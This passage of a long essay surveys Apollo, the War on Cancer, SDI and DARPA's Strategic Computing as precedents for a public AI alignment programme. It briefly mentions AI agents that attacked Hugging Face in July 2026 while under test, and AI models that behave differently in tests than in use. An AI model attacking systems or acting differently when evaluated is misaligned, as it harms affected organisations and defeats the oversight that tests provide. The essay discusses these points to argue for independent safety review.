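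The board severely criticised the capsule's quality, citing faulty wiring, leaks of flammable coolant, and a design with no fire protection. When North American delivered the capsule, 113 significant engineering changes were still outstanding. Investigators taking the burnt capsule apart found a wrench socket left inside.

The board recorded signs of haste, but none of its eleven findings named schedule pressure as a cause. NASA issued 209 pages of revisions to the test procedure the evening before the test and four more the next morning. The board concluded that the revisions had not contributed to the accident, though they came too late for staff to learn the procedure properly. Reporters and members of Congress asked whether the rush to the Moon had led to shortcuts. The evidence is consistent with that, but doesn't prove it. Six of the board's eight members worked for NASA, because Webb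 had persuaded President Johnson to let the agency investigate itself. The Senate committee judged the review objective because it was so critical of NASA's management, but an outside board might have looked harder at the timetable.

There were warnings before the fire. Phillips had sharply criticised North American's work in a 1965 report, but the criticism grew milder as it passed up the hierarchy, and Webb did not know about the report. A support contractor had also warned the spacecraft programme's manager about the danger of fire. NASA's central office had the authority to act on bad news, but this authority was of little use when the news did not reach it.

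Afterwards NASA strictly limited flammable material in the cabin, which the Senate committee considered the most important improvement. It developed a quick-opening hatch, treated every test in pure oxygen as hazardous and trained launch-pad crews for emergencies. It also created a flight safety office independent of the programme office. Webb replaced the spacecraft manager and made North American replace its head of space work. The first crew flew in October 1968, about twenty months later than planned.

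NASA still took risks to meet the deadline. When the lunar lander fell behind schedule in 1968, managers sent Apollo 8 around the Moon without one, although it was only the programme's second crewed flight. Webb was at first inclined to refuse. This time, unlike before the fire, the managers knew they were taking a serious risk and discussed it.

The fire is a useful warning for AI research because it happened during a test that nobody thought was dangerous. The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were also taking a test. An alignment programme would need its own safety reviewers, who could report problems without going through the people responsible for meeting the deadline.

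### How the money stopped

NASA's budget began to fall well before the landing. Johnson wanted to finish Apollo, but he was also paying for the Vietnam War and his social programmes, and did not want another project of that size. In August 1968 Webb started to shut down production of the Saturn V because it had no further missions. By 1970 NASA's share of federal spending was under 2 per cent, and from 1975 it stayed at about 1 per cent or less.

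NASA stated in its 1973 budget proposal that Apollo had accomplished its objectives and that "FY 1974 funding is not required." Few government programmes end so clearly, but Apollo had an agreed condition for stopping from the start, which the Manhattan Project had lacked. The disadvantage was that Congress had paid for a landing, and Webb could not persuade it to pay for what might come next. An alignment programme would face the same problem if it met a narrow goal while AI systems kept changing.

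### Did Apollo make the economy more productive?

People who call for new moonshots often say that Apollo paid for itself through new technology. The best test of that claim comes from Kantor and Whalley (2025), in the *American Economic Review* version of *Moonshot*. They could not simply compare places that received NASA money with places that didn't, because NASA looked for companies that were already good at the work and might have grown anyway.

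Instead they used the Soviet space programme to identify the technologies that spaceflight required. They compared the technical terms in declassified CIA estimates of Soviet space technology with those in American patents from before 1958. If a county's electronics patents, for instance, closely resembled the CIA's descriptions, they counted electronics in that county as "space-capable". Soviet choices were a good guide to what a space programme needed, but had little to do with which American industries were about to boom.

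Kantor and Whalley then followed manufacturing by county and industry from 1947 to 1992. Their method, called a triple difference, makes three comparisons:

1. how much an industry in a county changed after the space race began;
2. whether it changed more in space-capable places than in others;
3. whether that gap was wider in transport equipment and electronics, which received nearly nine tenths of NASA's manufacturing contracts, than in other industries.

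The third comparison removes the effects of anything that helped technically advanced places in general. In the working paper, the space-capable places were not growing unusually fast before 1958, which supports the method.

In *Technological spillovers* (2025), an American Economic Association interview about the published paper, Kantor said that the companies receiving NASA money grew by 35 to 50 per cent. The benefits did not spread to other industries in the same county or to neighbouring counties. Each dollar of NASA spending added about 30 cents to local output. Florida State University, where Kantor works, puts the figure for government spending in general at 60 to 80 cents. The companies hired more people and produced more, but there was little evidence that they became more productive, even by the early 1990s.

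The 2023 working paper assessed Apollo more favourably than the published version. It gave a multiplier of 1.6, about the same as for other government spending, and called the economic effects "meaningful", whereas the published abstract calls them "only modest". The working paper also estimated a yearly return to society of 77 per cent, but that figure depends on its own output estimates, so it can't be paired with the published multiplier. Neither version found that Apollo had made manufacturers more productive.

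The study covers only manufacturing and only NASA's contractors. It leaves out research at universities and at NASA's own centres, which may have spread more widely. Other public research seems to have had large benefits. ITIF's *CHIPS Act Could Boost US Productivity* (2025), from a Washington think tank, reports an estimate by Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens that federal research outside defence returns 140 to 210 per cent to society. The wartime research contracts also preceded decades of faster patenting, though patents aren't the same as output. Kantor attributes the difference to Apollo mostly combining and speeding up existing ideas, and says the benefits of funding fundamental science might spread further. Whalley says people should judge such a programme by how much they value the mission itself.

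### The case of computer chips

Integrated circuits, which put many electronic components on one chip, are the strongest counter-example. They were new and expensive in the early 1960s, but spacecraft and missiles needed them because they were small and used little power. In *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives*, Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues (2024) state that Apollo and the Minuteman missile together used more than 95 per cent of the chips made in 1965. They argue that these orders let manufacturers improve their production methods enough to sell to a much larger commercial market by the end of the decade.

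This is compatible with Kantor and Whalley's result. If chips became cheaper for every buyer in the country, a comparison between counties would miss most of the gain, because both groups of counties would benefit. The working paper also measured productivity from companies' revenue, which can understate progress when a product improves while its price falls.

But the chip figure is weaker evidence for Apollo than it looks. It does not separate Apollo from Minuteman, and the missile programme would have bought chips without a Moon landing. We also cannot tell from it how much later a commercial market would have developed without either programme. It is fair to credit government buyers, though not Apollo alone, with helping a young industry to grow. They helped by buying a product that already existed. A public alignment programme might help in the same way by promising to buy reliable testing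 tools, provided that somebody had already invented them.

### Why the model did not transfer

After 1969 Americans often asked why a country that could put a man on the Moon could not solve the problems of its inner cities. In *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977), the economist Richard Nelson argued that the tasks were different in kind. Engineers broadly knew how to reach the Moon, and a landing did not require powerful groups to give anything up or millions of people to live differently. People disagreed about the causes of urban poverty and what a solution would look like. Even where they agreed on the aim, often nobody knew which policy would achieve it. Better management could not make up for the disagreement or the missing knowledge.

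Cancer is a useful test of this argument because almost everyone agreed on the aim, so if Apollo's methods failed there, disagreement about the goal could hardly be the main reason. In 1969 campaigners took out newspaper advertisements telling President Nixon he could cure cancer, and some hoped for a cure by the US bicentennial in 1976. In January 1971 Nixon called for the kind of effort that had split the atom and reached the Moon. That December he signed the National Cancer Act, which authorised roughly $1.5 billion over three years.

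Some scientists objected that the knowledge needed to cure cancer was missing. Sol Spiegelman, a cancer researcher at Columbia University, compared an all-out search for a cure to attempting a Moon landing without knowing Newton's laws of gravity. Many researchers also opposed a plan for a separate cancer agency modelled on NASA. Congress kept the National Cancer Institute inside the National Institutes of Health, but let the institute send its budget request directly to the president.

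There was no general cure by 1976, and there still isn't one. Cancer turned out to be many diseases, and tumours can evolve resistance to drugs, whereas the Moon did not change in response to Apollo. In 1986 John Bailar and Elaine Smith pointed out in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the age-adjusted death rate from cancer had risen since 1950, and they called for more emphasis on prevention. The rate peaked in 1991 and had fallen by about a third by 2022. Better treatment and earlier detection helped, but so did the decline in smoking, which had little to do with the search for a cure.

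Defenders of the War on Cancer point to what researchers learned, as Wellerstein does. Doctors can now cure most children with the most common form of childhood leukaemia and most men with testicular cancer, although some of that progress began before 1971. In 1976 Michael Bishop, Harold Varmus and their colleagues showed that a cancer-causing gene in a chicken virus came from a normal gene in healthy cells. Discoveries like this led to drugs that target the faults in particular tumours, such as imatinib, which American regulators approved in 2001 for a form of leukaemia. Work on viruses that might cause cancer also helped scientists identify HIV in the 1980s.

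This is a good defence of paying for cancer research, but not of promising a cure by 1976. Much of the money went on finding out what cancer was, a problem that those who drew the comparison with Apollo had assumed was nearly solved.

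## The Strategic Defense Initiative, 1983 to 1993

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was an American research programme that looked for a way to destroy nuclear missiles in flight. President Reagan announced it on 23 March 1983, and critics soon named it Star Wars. By 1993 it had cost more than $30 billion, according to Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO 1993). Like the War on Cancer, SDI began before much of the necessary knowledge existed. It also had an opponent who could watch its progress and prepare.

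### From a shield for everyone to a stronger deterrent

In the speech, *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative* (Reagan, 1983), Reagan accepted that the threat of retaliation had prevented nuclear war for more than three decades. He asked for a way to destroy missiles before they reached the United States or its allies, and called on the scientists who had invented nuclear weapons to make them "impotent and obsolete". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Star Wars Speech* (2004) notes that about 80 per cent of the speech covered other matters. Reagan's *Diary Entry* (1983) for that day records that he and his staff had worked on the text for about 72 hours, up to the deadline.

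No technical panel had asked for such a goal. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had told Reagan in February that missile defence deserved more attention, but they had not promised a shield. A White House panel on military technology had heard briefings on one candidate weapon, the X-ray laser, in June 1982 and February 1983. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988) records that the estimated date for reaching the laser's main performance goal slipped by a few years between the two briefings.

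The main feasibility studies came after the speech. James Fletcher, a former head of NASA, led a panel that took a deliberately optimistic view of new technology and concluded that a layered defence might eventually work. Another panel, led by the strategist Fred Hoffman, advised that partial defences could be useful long before a complete one existed.

The government's stated aim soon moved towards Hoffman's. *Summer Study 1985* (1985), by the Eastport Study Group, a panel that advised SDI on computing, quotes a White House pamphlet from that January describing the purpose as finding technologies with potential for "strengthening deterrence". A future president and Congress would decide in the early 1990s whether to build anything. The Eastport group expected early defences to be far from perfect, and to matter mainly by making Soviet planners less sure of success. In January 1991 President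 George H. W. Bush reduced the aim again, to protection against limited strikes. The Clinton administration declared Star Wars over in May 1993, as GAO noted, and gave priority to defences against the shorter-range missiles that threatened troops and allies.

These changes made the programme more realistic but harder to judge. Whether a shield protects the population is a factual question, even if only a nuclear war could answer it. The effect of a partial shield on deterrence depends on what planners in Moscow believe, so supporters and opponents could both keep claiming to be right.

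### Three layers and what they assume

A long-range missile's flight has several phases, and SDI's planners wanted at least one layer of defence for each. In the boost phase, which lasts a few minutes, the engines burn brightly and the missile is large, fragile and easy to find. The missile then releases a "bus" carrying about ten warheads, and the bus sends each one along a slightly different path, possibly with decoys. In the midcourse phase, the warheads and decoys coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. A light balloon decoy moves through space just like a heavy warhead, so the two are hard to tell apart until the atmosphere slows the balloon. By then the last layer of defence may have only 40 seconds to act.

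Layers are attractive because their effects multiply. If three layers stop fractions p₁, p₂ and p₃ of the warheads that reach them, the number that get through an attack by N warheads is

N × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃).

If 10,000 nuclear warheads are fired at a defence with three layers, each stopping 80 per cent of the warheads that reach it, 10,000 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 80 get through. The whole system is 99.2 per cent effective, but the remaining 80 warheads could still destroy dozens of cities.

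The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose all three rely on one network of sensors, which misses 5 per cent of the warheads because a new coating hides them. No layer can intercept those 500 warheads. Another 76 of the remaining 9,500 get through at the old rate, so 576 warheads arrive instead of 80. Improving one layer from 80 to 90 per cent would then stop only 38 more.

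One layer of the defence can also overload the next by letting too many objects through. The 1987 *Report to the APS of the Study Group on Science and Technology*, written by Bloembergen, Patel and Avizonis for the American Physical Society (APS), estimated that Soviet missiles could release half a million warheads and decoys. Even if the boost layer stopped 80 per cent of them, 100,000 or more objects would enter the midcourse phase.

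Suppose the midcourse layer can handle exactly 100,000 objects, and the boost layer stops only 60 per cent of warheads. Then 4,000 warheads arrive among 200,000 objects, and the midcourse layer can handle only half of them. It stops 1,600 warheads instead of 3,200, and the last layer lets through 480 of the remaining 2,400. If the midcourse layer had unlimited capacity, the same shortfall in the boost layer would have raised the number of warheads getting through only from 80 to 160. These numbers are invented, but Bloembergen and colleagues worried about the same pattern, and warned that a defence close to saturation would get worse "catastrophically rather than linearly".

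Most orbiting weapons would also be out of range when the missiles were launched. The Eastport group estimated that a weapon with a range of 2,000 kilometres covers about 2.5 per cent of the Earth. If all the missiles took off from one place, only one weapon platform in forty could fire at them during boost. If the launches were spread over an area of 1,000 by 2,000 kilometres, about one in ten could. The Soviet Union could therefore weaken the most important layer of the defence by moving its launchers closer together.

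### What the physicists measured

The American Physical Society began its study of directed-energy weapons (lasers and particle beams) because scientists disagreed sharply after Reagan's speech. The panel included people from weapons laboratories, the armed forces and universities. It compared what each device had achieved with what missile defence would need.

| Device | Best reported result | What was missing |
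|---|---|---|
| Fluoride chemical laser | Over 200 kilowatts with an acceptable beam | At least 100 times the power |
| Iodine chemical laser | 5 kilowatts | At least 100,000 times the power |
| Excimer laser (ultraviolet light from excited gas) | Pulses of about 10 kilojoules | At least 10,000 times the energy per pulse |
| Free-electron laser (light from a fast electron beam) | Peaks of about 1 megawatt at a useful wavelength | An average of 1 gigawatt, and tests of several ideas that existed only in theory |
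| Neutral particle beam | Particles with several hundred million electronvolts of energy | About 100 times the current at that energy |

The mirrors, tracking systems and power supplies mostly needed improvements on a similar scale, and they all had to improve together. Each platform would use 100 to 700 kilowatts just to keep itself running, which implied perhaps a hundred or more nuclear reactors in orbit. The platforms would also be easier targets than the missiles because they would follow known orbits. A laser too weak to destroy a missile could still damage the defence's mirrors and sensors.

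Bloembergen and colleagues found too little information to decide whether these weapons were possible, and estimated that even in the best circumstances an informed decision would require a decade or more of intensive research. SDI's 1984 plan had scheduled its decisions on full demonstrations for 1990 to 1992, according to GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1993).

SDI's supporters attacked the study. Gregory Canavan, a physicist at Los Alamos, wrote a 70-page critique. In *Debate on APS Directed-Energy Weapons Study* (Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel, 1987), he challenged the study on ten technical points, which its two chairmen answered in turn. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, publicised objections by Canavan, Lowell Wood of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory and the physicist Frederick Seitz. Wood and Canavan argued, for example, that if the Soviet Union wanted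 to spin its missiles to spread a laser's heat, it would have to redesign them completely and accept a smaller payload, for very little gain.

They may have been right about spinning, but the study's main finding did not depend on any one countermeasure. A fairer complaint is that the study did not assess interceptors that destroy a target by colliding with it, to which SDI's managers shifted their short-term hopes while the panel was working. It also did not estimate costs.

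Later results broadly support the panel's caution. SDI's best chemical laser, Alpha, reached the megawatt range in tests between 1990 and 1992, but the panel's figures implied that even the easiest job in missile defence needed about 20 megawatts. SDI's managers reported meeting three of four goals for the space-based chemical laser, four of eight for the neutral particle beam and one of five for the ground-based laser, though the auditors did not verify this. Lack of money explains part of the shortfall, since the ground-based laser received only 72 per cent of its planned funding. But the particle beam received $47 million more than planned and still missed half its goals. In 1993 the managers thought they needed another four years and $777 million before they could decide on demonstrations of the remaining devices.

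The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, had already doubted Reagan's larger aim. In *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985) it concluded that the United States could not assure its population's survival if the Soviet Union was determined to prevent it.

### Could anyone trust the software?

Whatever weapons SDI used, computers would have to detect the launch, track the objects, pick out the warheads, assign weapons to them and check for hits, with little time for people to step in. In June 1985 David Parnas resigned from the SDI panel studying this problem. He had worked on software for military aircraft for more than eight years and had no general objection to defence work. He explained his reasons in eight short essays, reprinted in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985).

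Parnas starts by contrasting software with older kinds of engineering. A slightly heavier load on a bridge causes slightly more strain, so an engineer can test a few loads and infer how the bridge will behave under the loads in between. Software has an enormous number of separate states, and a small change in input can put it in a state that nobody has tested. Programmers find these errors mainly by running the software in realistic conditions and repairing it. Parnas gives the example of debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam.

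SDI's programmers would have to make assumptions about Soviet warheads and decoys, which the Soviets could change on the day of the battle. They could not know which sensors, weapons and communication links would survive, or test the software realistically beforehand, and they would have no time to repair it during the war. Parnas concluded that even if the software happened to be good, nobody would have grounds to believe it was.

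David Parnas did not think mathematical proof would make the SDI software trustworthy. The programs whose proofs he had seen in 1985 were under 500 lines long. Computers can now check much longer proofs, but his objection about specifications has lasted better. A proof shows that a program meets its specification, and nobody could write a trustworthy specification for targets nobody had seen.

The rest of the panel, the Eastport Study Group, reported that December. It thought the software was feasible with technology that could exist within several years, but agreed with Parnas that a full-scale test was impossible short of a war. It called battle management the "paramount strategic defense problem" and criticised SDI's contractors for designing the sensors and weapons first and treating the software as an extra that would cost less than 5 per cent of the total.

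The panel proposed a different design, made of small battle groups that could work with little coordination between them. It calculated that close coordination across the whole system, for instance to stop two weapons from shooting at the same target, improved performance by only about 20 per cent. With small groups, engineers could test one and infer how many of them would perform. The panel compared this with America's nuclear missiles, which had never been fired all at once either. If a missile hits its target in 16 tests out of 20, planners can expect a similar rate in a large attack, because a fault in one missile does not usually cause a fault in another.

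This deals well with accidental failures, but less well with failures that share a cause. The battle groups would probably run similar programs and look for the same signs of a warhead, so a decoy that fooled one could fool them all. The evidence about decoys was also poor. In 1989 a panel of the Army Science Board reported that the United States could not predict how even its own targets would look to optical sensors in space, because almost every experiment had produced anomalous results. The Eastport group wanted to rely heavily on simulation, but simulations built on such data could not show much about how the system would handle decoys.

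In *SDI: Technology, Survivability, and Software* (1988), the Office of Technology Assessment took a view closer to Parnas's. It saw a significant chance that the system would fail catastrophically when first used in a war. AI models that behave differently in tests than in use pose a related problem.

Parnas also objected to the way SDI judged research. He wrote that every member of the panel stood to profit if the programme continued, that none of them had built battle-management software, and that SDI's managers were too busy promoting the programme to assess the science. Some people told him they knew the software was impossible but wanted SDI to continue because it might pay for good research. Parnas asked whether that was honest, given that the public was paying in the hope of a shield. He thought worthwhile research belonged in an ordinary research programme.

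### The X-ray laser

The X-ray laser would have used a nuclear explosion in space to drive beams of X-rays at Soviet missiles. Scientists at Livermore had shown in an underground nuclear test that such a device could produce a laser beam. They disagreed about how close that brought them to a weapon.

On 22 December 1983 Edward Teller, Livermore's most famous physicist, wrote to Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, that the test results were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the laser was ready for engineering. Roy Woodruff, who ran nuclear weapon design at the laboratory, drafted a correction that changed the phrase to "solid qualitative agreement" and added that many physics questions were still open and that nobody had established a military use. The laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, said he preferred that Woodruff not send it, and Woodruff did not.

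A year later Teller wrote to Paul Nitze, the government's chief arms control negotiator, about a much brighter design called Super-Excalibur. He suggested that a single laser the size of an executive desk could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force if all the missiles were in view. The design then existed mostly as calculations, and nobody had tried it in a nuclear test. Woodruff drafted another letter of correction, calling such a weapon "Not impossible, but very unlikely". He wrote that at current funding Livermore would not achieve even the less ambitious Excalibur before the end of the century. Batzel again preferred that he not send the letter.

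Woodruff resigned from his post in October 1985 and later filed a grievance. When the grievance became public, the Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that the laboratory had used promising accounts of the laser to win more federal money.

The auditors found that the laboratory's official statements, including some of Woodruff's own, were often similar to Teller's. About two weeks after drafting his first correction, Woodruff sent Keyworth and others a memorandum saying that two of the three results were in "excellent quantitative agreement" with predictions, but that more experiments were necessary. He also spent about two hours explaining his objections to Nitze in person, but left nothing in writing. In April 1985 Wood briefed the director of the CIA using test results that the laboratory believed at the time but corrected that summer. Scientists who knew the programme disagreed about whether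 Teller and Wood had been accurate. The officials who had heard their claims told an Energy Department investigator, himself a former director of Livermore, that they did not feel misled.

These findings are a weaker defence of Teller than they seem. GAO used the laboratory's official statements as its standard and did not try to establish whether either side was correct. If the whole laboratory was too optimistic, Teller's agreement with it proves little. An earlier review, GAO (1986), had found "many unresolved issues" and noted doubts about some of the experimental data. Batzel told Congress in February 1986 that no data supported the desk-sized weapon, although he later said none refuted it.

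The dispute continued after the 1988 audit. Congressman Fortney Stark called the audit inaccurate, misleading and biased and asked for a retraction, which the auditors refused, according to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989). The Energy Secretary responded by discouraging open argument, according to the headline of the Los Angeles Times' *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*.

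On Apollo, criticism of a contractor had grown milder as it passed up through NASA. At Livermore, the optimistic claims reached the White House in writing, while the most direct corrections stayed in the laboratory. Secrecy made this worse because few outsiders knew enough to object. An alignment programme that studied confidential AI models would need to let dissenting scientists write to the same officials who receive the optimistic claims.

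### The interception of June 1984

SDI had one clear experimental success. Earlier American interceptors had carried nuclear warheads because they were not accurate enough to hit a target directly. In the Homing Overlay Experiment, the Army tried to destroy a dummy warhead over the Pacific by crashing an interceptor into it. After three failures, it succeeded on 10 June 1984, the first such interception, according to the SMDC/ARSTRAT Historical Office's *The first ‘hit-to-kill’ kinetic energy interceptor missile*. The Army had been studying the idea since the 1970s, so SDI deserves only part of the credit.

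In 1993 former officials and scientists alleged that the fourth test was a fraud. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says* repeated claims that its organisers had rigged it to secure hundreds of millions of dollars from Congress. GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) confirmed that the Defense Department had once had a deception plan to make near misses look like hits and so influence Soviet views of American technology. The plan covered the first two tests, did not affect their outcomes, and ended before the third. GAO did not confirm that the hit in the fourth test was false. The test records were consistent with a real collision, and the interceptor had found its target with its own infrared sensor rather than a hidden beacon.

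But the testers had made the target easier for that sensor to see, and the department did not tell Congress. GAO considered the change reasonable because nobody was sure how well the sensor would work. It was sensible for an early experiment, but it meant the test showed less about real warheads than a report of a hit would suggest. The department had not told Congress about the deception plan either, and a government that wants an enemy to overestimate its defences also has a motive to let its legislators overestimate them.

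### Nitze's price test

In February 1985 Nitze set out two conditions for deploying a defence. It had to survive an attack on itself, and it had to be "cost-effective at the margin", meaning that adding to the defence should cost less than overcoming the addition. Reagan adopted these criteria as policy. Congress then wrote a version of them into law, which barred deployment unless the president certified that the system met them. The second condition amounts to a cost-exchange ratio:

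cost-exchange ratio = defender's cost of stopping one more warhead ÷ attacker's cost of adding one more warhead

The ratio is the defender's cost of stopping each extra warhead divided by the attacker's cost of adding it. If it is above 1, the attacker can overwhelm the defence more cheaply than the defender can expand it.

Suppose an interceptor costs $5 million and the defender fires two at each target. Stopping another warhead then costs $10 million. If that warhead and its share of a missile cost the attacker $20 million, the ratio of the defender's cost to the attacker's is 0.5 and the defence passes the test. But the attacker could spend $5 million on ten decoys at $500,000 each. If the defender cannot tell them from warheads, it must fire 20 more interceptors at a cost of $100 million, and the ratio becomes 20. A defence therefore has to pass the test against the attacker's cheapest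 effective response, which is why the poor data on decoys mattered so much.

The ratio is also worse for weapons in orbit. If only one platform in forty is within range of a launch site, the defender has to launch forty to have one more in position.

Nitze's test was a good stage gate in principle, because it was numerical and he set it before anyone had to decide on deployment. But nobody had reliable numbers to put into it. Bloembergen and colleagues thought the attacker's countermeasures might be easier and cheaper to develop than the defensive weapons, but their reviewers noted that too little was known about the hardware to estimate the cost of a defence accurately. SDI ended before any president had to certify a system.

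### What $30 billion bought

By the end of the 1980s SDI's managers had turned to a simpler weapon called Brilliant Pebbles, which Teller and Wood promoted. Large numbers of small interceptors would orbit the Earth, each with its own sensors and computer, and ram missiles as they rose. This design fitted the Eastport group's preference for loose coordination, and a swarm would be harder to destroy than a few big platforms. But most of the interceptors would have been out of range at any moment. GAO reported that by 1993 the government had changed Brilliant Pebbles from a weapon it planned to buy into a technology project with much less money.

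When SDI was renamed in 1993, the United States had no working defence against long-range missiles. The programme had spent more than Apollo's $25.8 billion, but much less than Apollo after adjusting for inflation. About $4.9 billion of SDI's total had gone into directed-energy weapons, whose annual budget fell from a peak of $827 million in 1988 to $162 million in 1993. The collapse of the Soviet Union removed much of the reason for the programme, so not every cancelled project was a technical failure. Some cuts came before the collapse. In 1989 managers ended contracts for the ground-based laser's site and aiming system because they were short of money.

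The laser work had modest direct spillovers. Other users at the White Sands range in New Mexico took over facilities that had cost about $77 million, and the Air Force received a large piece of optical glass for a telescope. A more important spillover was adaptive optics, which changes the shape of a mirror many times a second to cancel atmospheric blurring. SDI helped pay for it because a ground-based laser would have to shoot through the atmosphere. The government declassified much of the military research in 1991, and large telescopes now use similar methods. Astronomers had proposed the idea in the 1950s and were developing it themselves, so the military money probably sped up its development rather than making it possible.

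The Army's collision test also had successors. Later American missile defences use much smaller vehicles, according to the National Air and Space Museum, which owns one of the test vehicles. Other predicted benefits are harder to trace. In 1985 *Harvest and Seedtime in C3I*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quoted an Air Force general who expected sweeping gains from SDI's battle-management spin-off. That forecast, made while the programme was competing for money, is not evidence that the gains arrived.

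### Did SDI help to end the Cold War?

Some of SDI's supporters argue that it succeeded without producing a shield, because it hastened the end of the Cold War. Soviet leaders took it seriously. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev came close to agreeing on very deep cuts in nuclear weapons, but the talks collapsed because Gorbachev wanted to confine SDI to the laboratory and Reagan refused. Former officials on both sides have said that fear of American technology strengthened the case for reform in Moscow. On this view, the Soviet economy could not support another expensive arms race, and even a small chance that the shield would work was enough to worry the leadership.

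The timing is a problem for this argument. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped demanding limits on SDI as a condition for a treaty on medium-range missiles. He signed the treaty that December, when SDI was still well funded. Soviet scientists had also told their government that it could defeat a shield for much less than the Americans would spend on building one. Pavel Podvig, a researcher who studied the papers of a Soviet arms official, concluded that SDI had little to do with Gorbachev's reforms. SDI did help the Soviet arms industry win support for its own projects. The weak Soviet economy and Gorbachev's own aims may be enough to explain the reforms. Critics can also point out that SDI prevented an agreement at Reykjavik.

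The evidence leans against SDI having had a large effect on Moscow, but nobody can observe how the 1980s would have gone without it. If the programme did influence Soviet leaders, it was because of what they believed about the shield, whether or not it could work. A public alignment programme could not succeed through belief alone, because people would rely on its methods to control real AI systems.

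## DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, 1983 to 1993

In October 1983, DARPA published a plan for Strategic Computing, a programme to create machine intelligence in about ten years. It is the closest precedent in subject matter for a public alignment programme. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) puts its total cost at just over $1 billion. The programme helped to produce better speech recognition, some useful planning software and several new kinds of computer, but it did not achieve the machine intelligence described in the plan.

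### How DARPA sold the programme

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office and had helped design the internet, believed that chips, computer design and AI software were all ready for rapid progress. He also wanted to support computer scientists whose budgets the government had cut in the mid-1970s. Roland and Shiman write that he conceived the programme as "a source of patronage for his professional family". That comes close to capture of the programme by the researchers it funded, although Kahn also thought the country was wasting their talent.

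Competition from Japan made the programme seem urgent. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry had started the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that would reason logically, using many processors at once. Many members of Congress found this more alarming than the Soviet Union, and American researchers used it to argue for more money. The threat was much smaller than it looked. The Japanese project advanced research on parallel programming but failed commercially, and the American lead in AI and software grew over the decade. Strategic Computing was only partly responsible for that lead growing, because even some of its supporters thought Japan had already chosen the wrong direction before the United States responded.

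Kahn wanted to fund a broad base of technology and see what it made possible. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, thought Congress would not pay for anything so vague. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* recounts that Cooper insisted on specific military applications with dates attached. Issues in Science and Technology's review *Computer technology* notes that each application was meant to appeal to a different service. The Army would get a robotic vehicle, the Air Force an electronic assistant for pilots, and the Navy software for managing battles.

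### Inventions on a timetable

DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) arranged the work as a pyramid. Networks, design tools and chip-making services formed the base. Above them came microelectronics, then computers with many processors working in parallel, and then software for vision, speech, language and expert systems. An expert system is a program that applies rules collected from human specialists, such as which valve to check when fuel pressure drops. The three applications sat near the top and were supposed to "pull" everything below them by setting requirements. For example, the speed required of the Army's vehicle determined how fast its vision software had to work, and therefore how fast a computer had to be built to run it.

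The plan gave dates for the software as well. These are some of its targets, by financial year:

| Field | 1986 | 1988 | Final target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | Recognise simple terrain and crude objects | Match landmarks to a map in simple terrain | Carry out reconnaissance in changing surroundings (1992) |
| Speech | 100 words from a known speaker in severe noise | Sentences from a 1,000-word vocabulary, after adapting to the speaker | Sentences from a 10,000-word vocabulary, from any speaker (1992) |
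| Language | Some understanding of commands and database queries | Paragraph-length intelligence reports on air threats | Help several users to plan, drawing on streams of text (1993) |

DARPA estimated the computing power it needed by scaling up from laboratory experiments. One university robot took 15 minutes to analyse the scene for each metre it moved down a corridor. DARPA's planners calculated that a military vehicle would eventually need a trillion operations a second for vision alone. Reasonably priced computers at the time managed fewer than 100 million.

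The dates had a weaker basis. Clinton Kelly, who ran the vehicle project, helped ask experienced vision researchers what schedule would be reasonable. He found their answers too cautious and, as he later recalled, "sort of added twenty percent to them." The researchers objected strenuously, and Kelly agreed to a compromise that he considered too easy and they still considered too hard.

Good Science Project finds that computing power advanced about as fast as the planners expected. They could extrapolate from a long record of steady improvement in chips. Computer vision had no such record, because nobody yet knew which method would work, so a date for it was little more than a hope. An alignment programme could likewise sensibly schedule the purchase of computers or the completion of a set of tests, but not the discovery of a reliable way to train AI systems.

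### The land vehicle

The plan described a vehicle that could cross up to 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, choose its own route, identify targets and report back. In August 1984 the aerospace company Martin Marietta won the main contract, worth $10.6 million. It built an eight-wheeled box about the size of a small lorry, with a video camera to find the road.

At the first demonstration, near Denver in May 1985, the vehicle followed 1,016 metres of road in just under 18 minutes, a slow walking pace. DARPA said this was 100 times faster than any earlier autonomous vehicle. The road was paved and mostly straight, and the rules let the vehicle drive up to a quarter of the course without its vision system. It passed a harder test that November, which included a sharp bend and a turn at a junction, and another in June 1986.

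These successes depended on narrow conditions. Shadows, low sun, patches of new asphalt, and dirt left on the road by other vehicles all confused the vision system. It could find the edge of the road in one test and lose it in the next. The engineers also found that no single road-following program worked everywhere. One assumed flat ground, another handled hills but not curves, and a third handled both but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers. Before one demonstration the team ran more than 400 tests in two months, including 60 runs over the whole track. A good performance after that much rehearsal was evidence that the vehicle could handle that track, but little evidence that it could handle open country. Parnas had made a similar objection to the missile shield's software.

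The demonstrations also displaced research. DARPA added the May 1985 demonstration to the original schedule, perhaps to impress Congress during its budget hearings, and later added a yearly preview. Martin Marietta therefore bought proven components and wrote software for the next test. University researchers were supposed to test experimental programs on the vehicle, but it was usually in use for rehearsals. Its computers did not run the researchers' usual operating system or connect to their network. Pressure for speed also ruled out some experiments that researchers could do properly only at low speed.

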